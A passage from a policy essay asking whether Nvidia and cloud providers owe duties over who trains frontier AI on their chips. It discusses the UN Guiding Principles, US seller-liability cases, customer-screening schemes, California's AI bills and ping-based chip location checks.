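The last step of the argument relies on the moral principle that people who can foresee severe harm from what they supply, and can reduce it without much sacrifice, should do so. One objection is that this principle covers far too many people, since electricity companies, builders and the universities that taught the engineers all provide something a laboratory needs.

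I think the objection limits the duty but doesn't remove it. Most of those suppliers are easier to replace or know little about the laboratory's plans, and American electricity utilities generally have a legal duty to serve whoever pays. Nvidia sells a product designed for AI, is hard to replace quickly, and has planned hardware together with OpenAI. TSMC and ASML are even harder to replace, so the argument would apply to them too. But they are further from the laboratories and know less about who will end up with the chips, so it would be reasonable to expect less of them.

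### Causing, contributing and being linked

The most widely accepted account of what companies owe people outside the company is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, developed the 31 principles for the UN, and its Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. Because they concern human rights, they cover only some of the harms people fear from frontier AI. But a model that helped someone spread a deadly pathogen would clearly affect the right to life. Simkin and colleagues also write that Nvidia's own principles for trustworthy AI derive from human rights and legal principles.

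The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014) explains that a company's responsibility for human rights goes beyond obeying national law and applies equally where the law is weak, absent or unenforced. On this account, Huang's promise to "comply fully" describes only part of what Nvidia owes. The Guiding Principles create no new legal obligations, however, so a company that ignored them would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with investors and customers.

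What a company should do depends on how it is involved in the harm:

- A company causes harm through its own conduct, for example by denying its workers the right to organise. It should stop, and help to put the harm right.
- A company contributes to harm when its conduct helps somebody else do it. The United Nations gives the examples of financing a construction project that will entail forced evictions, and of setting a supplier a deadline it cannot meet without breaking labour standards. The company should end its contribution, use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains, and help to put things right.
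- A company's products, services or operations may be directly linked to harm through a business relationship, even though the company did not contribute. One example is a supplier that secretly passes work to a contractor using forced labour. The company should try to prevent or reduce the harm, but the principles do not expect it to provide a remedy.

In this scheme, a company's leverage, meaning its influence over whoever is doing the harm, affects what it can reasonably do but not whether it has a responsibility. Having little say over a laboratory's tests would not relieve Nvidia of responsibility, and its size and power alone would not make it responsible.

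The United Nations counts indirect business relationships as well as direct ones, so a chipmaker's sale through a server maker and a neocloud would still count. Shift's *About This Interactive Version*, an online edition of the principles with their official commentary, adds that a company's "activities" include its omissions. A company's effort should match the risk. In the United Nations' example, a gold trader with 20 employees that buys from countries in conflict may need formal checking systems despite its size.

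### One sale to a lawful laboratory

Suppose an American laboratory buys 50,000 Nvidia accelerators from a server maker. The laboratory breaks no law, but cuts its safety tests short to release a model sooner. Criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die.

Nvidia did not cause the deaths. The criminals did, and the laboratory's haste made the attack easier.

On an ordinary sale, Nvidia probably did not contribute to the deaths either. The nearest example is the lender to the construction project, but that lender funds a plan that includes the evictions, whereas the laboratory did not plan the deaths. The answer might change if Nvidia had learned that the laboratory was skipping tests and had rushed it more chips, or had pressed it to launch early. Nvidia's investments bring it closer to contributing. Under its letter of intent with OpenAI, Nvidia would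 invest as the systems came into use, which would reward building data centres quickly, though that is still well short of rewarding careless testing.

The deaths would probably be directly linked to Nvidia's products through its business relationships, since the laboratory trained the model on Nvidia's chips. Under the United Nations' explanation, a direct link is one that runs through another company, and a company can be directly linked to harm that its own activities did not cause. The explanation's examples involve lenders and buyers rather than a seller and its customer, so a sceptic could still argue that the chips are too far removed from the attack. But chip sales seem to fit the definition, even if they are near the edge of it.

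Nvidia would then have a responsibility to try to prevent such harm, both before and after the sale. It might ask large buyers how they test their models, or give priority to those with sound precautions. It would not owe the hospital compensation. If Nvidia knew the laboratory was repeatedly careless and kept supplying it without raising the matter, the case that Nvidia had contributed to the harm would be much stronger, since failing to act can count as contributing.

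### Sugar, morphine and guns

American courts have considered the narrower question of when a seller shares legal responsibility for a buyer's crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans, some of which ended up with illegal distillers. A jury convicted the sellers of conspiracy, but an appeal court reversed the convictions and the Supreme Court agreed. The justices held that a supplier who doesn't know about a conspiracy does not join it by selling goods that further it. In the appeal court, Judge Learned Hand had gone further, writing that to be guilty a seller must "in some sense promote their venture himself". The Supreme Court left open whether a seller who did know of the conspiracy would be guilty.

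Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the Court upheld a drug company's conviction. The company sold morphine by mail order, with discounts for large quantities, and one of its customers was a doctor in a small South Carolina town who was supplying the drug illegally. His orders eventually reached at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so each month he was buying about 25 times an average doctor's annual supply. The justices distinguished morphine from sugar because the law restricted its sale, so a seller could infer much more about a buyer's intentions from unusual orders. They also relied on the company's methods and how long it had dealt with the doctor, and said that a single knowing sale of restricted goods would not always be enough.

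In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico, which had sued American gun companies, alleging that they had aided illegal sales by dealers who supplied traffickers. A 2005 federal law shields gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, except where a company knowingly broke the law on gun sales. The Court held that Mexico's allegations did not meet this exception. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that a company doesn't aid a crime merely by knowing that some people misuse its products, even if it could do more to stop them. She also noted that the manufacturers sold to distributors rather than directly to the dealers.

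An accelerator can resemble sugar when it is sold in the United States, where anyone may generally buy one. It is more like morphine when it is sold abroad, because export rules restrict where it can go. An order from Southeast Asia that far exceeded the buyer's data-centre space would therefore look more like the doctor's morphine orders. Sellers of restricted technology do face penalties. According to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety, an American company pleaded guilty and paid $140 million over chip software that powered the Chinese military's simulations of hypersonic missiles.

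These cases offer very little help with the laboratory that skipped its tests, because they are about sellers whose buyers committed crimes or agreed to commit them, and the laboratory did neither. The cases also don't show that sellers have no moral duty, since the judges were deciding who was guilty of conspiracy or could be sued under a particular statute.

The legal test also gives sellers an incentive to know less, because knowing more raises their risk of liability. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed. That claim is reassuring if the chips were all in place, but if they were not, Nvidia would find it hard to plead ignorance. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.) Under the Guiding Principles, by contrast, a company should investigate its involvement in harm and be able to show that it has.

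### Screening orders for DNA

Gene-synthesis companies are the closest precedent for sellers taking on such a duty before any law required it. A researcher sends in a DNA sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and mails it back. Almost all orders are harmless, but somebody could order parts of a dangerous virus.

In 2009 several gene synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. Members compare the sequences customers order with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, check who the customers are, and follow up on anything suspicious. The US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. The industry adopted these checks without waiting for a legal requirement, although its product, like a GPU, has mostly benign uses.

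The consortium says that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity. Customers can still order from other suppliers, and some laboratories can now make short pieces of DNA on their own machines. Screening can also fail. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped the disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus that they ordered. A 2024 federal policy directed researchers with government funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

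The comparison with gene synthesis supports checks on customers much better than checks on content. A gene-synthesis company can read the sequence it is about to make, while Nvidia sells the same accelerator to everybody, and an order doesn't reveal which model the buyer will train. But Nvidia's share of the GPU market is about as large as the whole consortium's share of gene synthesis, so it could screen most buyers without persuading its competitors to do the same. The consortium's members have a harder problem, because a company that screens carefully can lose business to one that doesn't.

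### Four commitments a chipmaker could make

A duty of "some care" could mean very different things. The mildest of four possible commitments is to check who buyers are and where the chips go, and Nvidia has already accepted part of this commitment. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by BIS. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect equipment in person after delivery, but that it has not disclosed penalties for customers who don't comply.

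Congress was preparing to turn a version of this into law. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says that it does not require a particular technology and would allow periodic on-site audits instead of electronic tracking. The center adds that companies would have to prove where the chips are, so the government would not track them itself. Warren, another supporter, wants a broad rule, and Eastland quotes her as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Nvidia's own programme covers only one group of customers, and the company can change it at any time.

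Even perfect tracking would not reduce the risk from a careless laboratory in Texas. A chipmaker could address that risk by supplying very large orders only to buyers with a published safety framework. No one appears to have proposed this. The closest idea, in Sastry and colleagues' paper, is that cloud companies could demand the results of a safety audit before giving a developer access to compute for a large deployment.

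Nvidia would write the commitment into its sales contracts. Anyone buying more than a set number of chips would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a neocloud would have to require the same of any tenant renting a large share of its chips. Nvidia would stop filling new orders if the buyer withdrew its framework. The leading laboratories would have to change little, because they already have frameworks. The requirement would matter more for newcomers and for a laboratory that wanted to abandon its promises.

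It has two weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues warn against letting cloud companies decide who meets the conditions, because they profit from granting access. Nvidia would have the same conflict of interest, and it has also invested in some of the buyers. A requirement to publish a document also does little to ensure its quality. Nvidia's own framework would meet the requirement, though it sets no capability thresholds.

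A chipmaker could instead report very large orders to a government and leave the judgement to officials. Sastry and colleagues discuss a broader version, an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of cutting-edge AI chips. Each chip might carry a unique physical identifier, and auditors could check the registry to find diverted chips and establish who was liable. They suggest that the registry could cover only certain chips or volumes to protect the privacy of small buyers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI placed a similar duty on buyers, requiring companies to report large computing clusters that they acquired or owned. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

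A voluntary commitment would commit Nvidia to telling the government who had placed an order above a set size, what they had bought and where it was going. This fits Nvidia's view that officials should make the decisions, and it would give them early notice of who could soon train a very large model. But most AI development takes place on rented chips, so a report would often name a neocloud rather than the laboratory renting its chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that a central record of compute would attract spies and commercial rivals.

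The strongest commitment would be to build conditions of use into the chip. In one design that Sastry and colleagues describe, a small processor on the accelerator holds a digital licence, which the chipmaker administers and a regulator periodically renews. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. Another design limits how fast a chip can communicate with chips outside an approved group, so that a buyer could use a modest number together but could not assemble a huge training cluster. A third would allow a large training run to start only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

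Sastry and colleagues call these mechanisms "highly speculative" and think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm is extremely high. An attacker who gained control of a remote switch could disable computers that people depend on. Sastry and colleagues also mention that chipmakers could use the same mechanism to enforce their own terms of service. Nvidia could then adopt such limits without a law, but it would also gain the power to decide whether another company's property works.

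Nvidia already accepts technical limits on how its own models are used. Simkin and colleagues write that a model with the highest risk score can drop a level if Nvidia evaluates it under well-defined conditions and then uses technical controls to restrict it to those conditions. The equivalent for an accelerator would be much harder to define, because the buyer has not yet trained the model that would need evaluating.

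## The case for putting the duty on cloud companies, developers or governments

Suppose again that a neocloud buys 50,000 accelerators and rents them to a laboratory, which trains a general-purpose model on them. Nvidia may have no contract with the laboratory, but the neocloud knows who it is, bills it and can cut off its access. The laboratory decides what to train, how to test the model and when to release it. A government can regulate both companies and punish violations. Someone worried about careless training could therefore agree that compute matters and still think Nvidia is the worst placed of the four to do anything about the problem.

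### What a cloud company can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give the fullest version of this view. They want cloud companies to work for regulators much as banks and airlines already do. An airline checks who its passengers are, keeps records and refuses boarding in certain cases. A cloud company would have four similar jobs:

- security, which means helping to protect model weights and other secrets from thieves;
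- record keeping, mainly of who used how much compute;
- verification, which means checking customers' identities and whether their use matches what they have declared;
- enforcement, which means limiting or cutting off customers who break the rules.

Record keeping would require little new work, because cloud companies already count chips and hours to write their bills. Those two numbers put a ceiling on what a customer could have trained:

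operations ≤ number of chips × peak speed × seconds of use

A cluster of 50,000 H100s could perform at most about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run. The neocloud could calculate this without seeing the laboratory's code.

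The bill alone would not show whether the laboratory used the time to train one large model, train ten smaller ones or serve users. Heim and colleagues think a cloud company could probably tell, because training and serving produce different patterns of network traffic and power use. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), published a few months later, lists reliable classification of customers' work as an unsolved problem, especially when a customer adds noise to its computing patterns to hide what it is doing.

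A cloud company knows much less about how carefully its customer works. Heim and colleagues say that it cannot check which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code or data. They hope to change this with confidential computing, which uses a sealed area of a processor to keep code private while producing proof of certain facts about what ran. Nobody had fully tested it for this purpose when they wrote. For now, the neocloud might discover that its tenant had trained a very large model without telling the government, but not that the tenant had skipped half its safety tests.

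### Checking customers the way banks do

A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, which a chipmaker cannot do after a sale. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, add that small exports of chips may each be harmless, but a buyer can combine them into a large cluster that nobody else controls. This is a good reason to prefer checks on renting over limits on sales, at least for customers willing to rent.

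Egan and Heim's scheme borrows from banks' rules against money laundering. A government would set a threshold, at first about the compute used to train GPT-4. Customers approaching it would have to prove their identity, name their directors and main owners, and explain how they planned to use the compute. The cloud company would track each customer's total, with warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without being checked. Few customers would notice the scheme, because orders this large usually go through a sales team. Egan and Heim also named Nvidia as one of the companies offering the most advanced compute, alongside Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. A duty on cloud companies would therefore apply to Nvidia whenever it rented out enough of its own chips.

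The history of banking gives some reason to make such checks a legal duty. Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks obeyed them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. More customers also tried to evade the rules, often by splitting large deposits into smaller ones.

A developer could split a training run in the same way, doing part of it with one cloud company and then moving the partly trained model to another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across several, or across countries. Heim and colleagues argue that a new frontier model usually needs about ten times the compute of the last one. If the threshold sits just above today's models, hiding the next one would take more than ten providers, and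 not many companies can supply compute on that scale. This seems right for the biggest runs, but a developer could avoid a threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a run of 2 × 10²⁶ by splitting it evenly among three providers.

Later work has found a harder problem, which is that dangerous uses may not need a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the cloud argument from training models to running them, but reports the objection that powerful models anyone can download make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that cloud companies could look for several warning signs together, such as a sudden rise in compute along with signs of dangerous content. They add that nobody has studied in depth whether this would be legal, affordable or technically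 possible. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns one of the largest clouds, so they have some interest in the answer.

### Why developers and governments come into it

These limits suggest that the main duty to train carefully should fall on the developer. Only the developer chooses the training data, runs the tests before release and can hold a model back when the results are bad. A cloud company could ask its tenant for a safety report, and Nvidia could ask a buyer for one, but both would rely on the developer's account of its own work.

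Governments can require companies to report on their frontier AI work and punish false reports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists four possible requirements. Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. The paper argues that the burden would be small because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does one or two a year. It also proposes that only companies that take part could get the newest chips. Chip sales would then help enforce safety rules, as critics of Nvidia want, but a government would set the condition.

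*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a stricter plan, in which the law would require cloud companies to refuse large amounts of compute to anyone they had not verified, and regulators would inspect the companies' records to confirm that they complied. Heim and colleagues more modestly present checks by cloud companies as an addition to rules for developers, partly because developers have reasons to hide bad results and someone should be able to check their reports.

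### Two attempts to write the cloud's duty into law

The US Commerce Department proposed a national version in January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained very large models. The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to combat cyberattacks, and President Biden's 2023 order added the training reports. Critics thought the identity checks would be useless against hackers, bad for privacy and costly for American cloud companies.

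The proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would have done little about a careless laboratory in Texas. It also gave the government no explicit power to make a cloud company stop a foreign customer's training run over the risk that someone might later misuse the model. The Commerce Department had not issued a final version when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. The federal government has since concentrated on foreign access, and in November 2026 it issued a rule restricting remote use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad (BIS 2026).

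California came closer to covering domestic customers. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was mainly about developers but also placed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to find out who the customer was and assess whether it meant to train one. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, operators would also have had to be able to shut down the resources used for the training. Legislators changed much else in the bill, including a requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but kept the duty on cluster operators.

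The bill's definition of a cluster left a gap. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a cluster had to be capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, with fast links between its machines. That is about 100,000 H100s. The neocloud with 50,000 H100s would have fallen below that threshold, although it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Biden's order set the same threshold for clusters that companies had to report, and Heim and colleagues noted that this threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training. The gap would have narrowed as faster chips replaced the H100.

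Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not single out the bill's duty on cluster operators, so the veto is weak evidence that cloud checks are politically impossible.

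### The laws that passed bind developers

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. It kept the earlier plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but dropped the duty on private cluster operators. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law gives a cloud company or a chipmaker any duty towards the people who train on its hardware.

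California's SB 53 already requires the richest developers to publish a safety framework, so Nvidia would achieve less by filling very large orders only for buyers that have one. That condition would still cover newcomers with little revenue, which SB 53 exempts from publishing a framework however large their models are, and foreign laboratories that do no business in California.

Leaving out cloud companies means relying more on developers' own reports, though. If a developer claimed its largest run was below 10²⁶ operations, its cloud company would have billing records that could prove the claim wrong. California can investigate afterward, but no law requires the cloud company to check the claim against its records. A duty to keep the records and answer questions about them would fill much of this gap without asking anyone to judge the customer's safety work.

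### Is Nvidia an exception?

Nvidia's critics could reasonably ask whether other suppliers of compute accept duties that Nvidia does not. The best comparisons are Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all design accelerators, rent out compute and have published safety frameworks. AMD is the closest comparison as a seller. The entries on thresholds and halting come from METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks.

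| Company | Main way of supplying compute to AI developers | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Rents out its own accelerators and Nvidia's | Yes | Development and deployment | Its own |
| Amazon | Rents out its own accelerators and Nvidia's | Yes | Deployment | Its own |
| Microsoft | Rents out compute, mostly on Nvidia chips | Yes | Development and deployment | Its own |
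| Nvidia | Sells accelerators | No | Development | Its own |
| AMD | Sells accelerators | No framework listed | No framework listed | None |

None of these frameworks covers what customers train. Amazon, for example, promises safeguards when "an Amazon frontier model" crosses one of its thresholds. Anthropic trains on Amazon's chips, but its models are outside that promise, however capable they become. Anthropic has its own framework, so the gap matters little in its case. But a customer without one could train an equally powerful model on the same chips, and Amazon's framework would not cover it.

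AMD is not among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR compared. It was also not on METR's earlier list of Seoul signatories that had yet to publish a framework. AMD has strong reasons to think about frontier models, since it agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of GPUs. Another chipmaker, Samsung, has published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones, according to METR.

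Nvidia therefore draws the boundary where its peers typically do. This fairly answers the charge that Nvidia is dodging a duty its peers accept, but it doesn't show that the boundary is right, because all of these companies would bear the cost of moving it.

At least one cloud company, Microsoft, supports a legal duty for itself. In 2023 its president, Brad Smith, called for know-your-customer checks on the use of powerful AI infrastructure. Egan and Heim cite his call as evidence that the industry might cooperate. Cloud companies could also start without a law. Heim and colleagues suggest that they add safety conditions for AI development to their terms of service, which every customer accepts.

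### Objections to a private gatekeeper

A company that decides who may train a large model could refuse people for bad reasons. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs include a senior manager who currently has a post at a research institution in a country of concern, unclear sources of funding, and a request for far more compute than leading models use. An honest start-up with a secretive investor and a manager who also teaches at a university in Beijing would show two of these signs. Egan and Heim would have the cloud company report such customers rather than turn them away, but a firm that can be fined for accepting a bad customer and not for refusing a good one will often refuse such customers. Some banks have responded to money-laundering rules by closing the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer businesses.

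The largest cloud companies also compete with their customers. Google builds its own models and rents chips to Anthropic, so if it cut Anthropic off on safety grounds, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason. Heim and colleagues also worry about the opposite danger, that a cloud company with a stake in a laboratory will overlook a false report. They accept that the cost of compliance could keep out small companies and give the biggest clouds even more power.

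Customer confidentiality is another difficulty. The size and timing of a training run can reveal a laboratory's plans, and foreign customers may fear, with some reason, that the American government will see the records. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Goemans and colleagues cite a criticism that know-your-customer rules for clouds would conflict with privacy law. Checking only the few companies that place enormous orders would reduce this problem, since the most sensitive personal information would belong to a few directors and owners.

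To catch a customer who splits a run between providers, cloud companies would need to share information about their customers, but American antitrust law restricts what rivals may tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest that the government publish guidance on what is allowed, as it has done for sharing information about cyberattacks. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

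Most of these objections are weaker when a government writes the rule. Officials would set the threshold and the grounds for refusal, so the cloud company would apply a public standard rather than its own. Heim and colleagues also want customers to be able to appeal. Nvidia raises similar worries when it argues for leaving such choices to governments, although it competes less directly with the leading laboratories than Google does.

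### Customers who own their chips

Duties on cloud companies do not work well for developers such as Meta, which buys accelerators and trains models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own provider, but accept that it would then be checking on itself. They suggest inspections, protection for whistleblowers and the kind of supervision that regulators apply to corporations that own banks. Egan and Heim add that covering companies' own data centres would probably need a new executive order, and leave open whether the scheme should include companies that sell hardware.

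The chipmaker may be the only other company that knows how much compute these developers have bought. This is the best argument for giving the seller some duty, even if cloud companies and developers carry most of it. If Nvidia reported very large orders to the government, a report on Meta's order would name the developer, while a report on a neocloud's order often would not. Nvidia would learn less than a cloud company does, because it does not bill Meta for each hour of use.

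A duty on sellers would still miss Google, because no outside cloud company or chip vendor can question it about a training run on its own chips. Laws that bind developers apply to Google, but they depend heavily on what it chooses to disclose. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not provide for inspections of the data centres where training happens.

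## Whether a seller can know where its chips are

A chipmaker's duty to monitor the chips it sells depends on whether it can find them afterwards. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, and said the supply chain was too complicated to track. The chips got there "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", he said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Yet three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run software that shows where its accelerators are.

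Both positions are partly right. A seller can cheaply and almost immediately learn roughly where an accelerator is if it is in a running, connected server. This doesn't work while the chip is in a box, and much of the smuggling seems to happen before anyone plugs the chip in.

### How chips go missing

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who described two features of the trade that help smugglers. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American officers have few chances to intercept them. A chip also changes hands several times before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual scheme in Transformer's *Chip location verification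 is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. He said some shipments contain a handful of GPUs and others 10,000.

Nobody knows how much compute has been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same processing power) through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and journalists' investigations point to nearly 300,000, which would be a little under half of the smuggling if the median is right and about a fifth if the top of the range is. This detection rate is the hardest number to pin down, and Feldgoise said it makes a big difference to any estimate.

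Trade and procurement records document far less smuggling than Epoch AI estimates. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Competent smugglers keep their goods out of such records, so these small numbers do not refute Epoch AI's estimate, but they are a reason to treat its upper end with caution.

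By December 2025, US prosecutors had charged smuggling rings with trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of GPU servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

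Nvidia's account of chip smuggling has changed. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and the company dismissed stories of smuggling as "tall tales". According to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access to*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Nvidia and Huang denied that such smuggling existed until the Justice Department brought indictments that year. By October 2026 Nvidia was saying that the known diversion was negligible compared with the capacity China already had. If Epoch AI's median estimate is anywhere near right, that claim was badly wrong.

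The early denials were also weak because Nvidia had little basis for assuring anyone that no chips had been diverted. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*, citing Reuters, noted in May 2025 that Nvidia had publicly said it could not track its products after sale.

### Measuring distance by delay

The most discussed way of finding a chip is ping-based location verification, which times a signal to the chip and back. The check has four steps:

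1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered this particular challenge.
4. The server works out the greatest distance that the signal could have covered in the time.

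No signal travels faster than light, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a signal, the round trip can be at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cautious inspector might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, in case part of the route is not fibre. This raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

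Suppose a neocloud says its accelerators are in the Malaysian state of Johor, and the landmark is across the strait in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal would take about 20 milliseconds to get there and back through fibre, and at least 13 even in a vacuum. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it.

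A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the Johor chip takes 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, or it could be in Johor on a congested network. The check can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it has been moved, so a slow reply is only a reason to look further. Landmarks also have to be close to the data centres they check, especially near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China. That is hard to achieve because the reply time includes the time the chip takes to sign.

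Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* accepts the loss of precision because export rules mostly depend on which country a chip is in. The method does not reveal a chip's exact address or the data it is processing.

Verifying chips' location also looks cheap. IAPS put the cost of the software at less than $1 million, and estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most a few per cent of the value of the servers in the October arrest. Google may already do something similar. Two sources told Reuters that its parent company tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU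 tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This is easier for Google than for a seller, because Google owns both the chips and the buildings.

The biggest gap in delay checks is the period before installation. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that they give little visibility while chips are in transit or storage. They also cannot reach data centres that stay off the internet for security. To follow some chips in transit, American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

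Nvidia has argued that location checks are not foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but replies that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fool the check for many thousands of chips. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to stop China from building large clusters. The argument is weaker for small buyers, such as a university that wants 20 GPUs, but they matter much less.

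The last limitation is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, even if the chip was never smuggled. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) points out that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. In *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Aqib Zakaria estimated that Chinese firms could remotely use almost a million H100-equivalents in Southeast Asia, about as much compute as all the Chinese-designed chips in China. Those accelerators could all be where their export papers say they are, and would then pass a location check.

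### Sending an inspector, or taking the company's word

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five ways to check where chips are: on-site inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes ping checks. They argue that a good method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and ping checks met all four criteria, and the others all fell short on security.

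They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of the two remaining methods and the number of diverted chips each would find. On-site inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario, although this result depends on the simulation's assumptions. Feldgoise himself said that ping checks have serious limitations, and CSET recommends keeping inspections as a supplement, particularly to follow up on suspicious cases.

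Pinging chips from a server costs less per check than sending an inspector. An inspector who visits every three months sees a data centre on four days a year, and each visit costs about as much as the last. A server can ping the same chips every hour, or 8,760 times a year, at almost no extra cost.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ping check | That a connected chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Does not cover chips in transit, in storage or offline |
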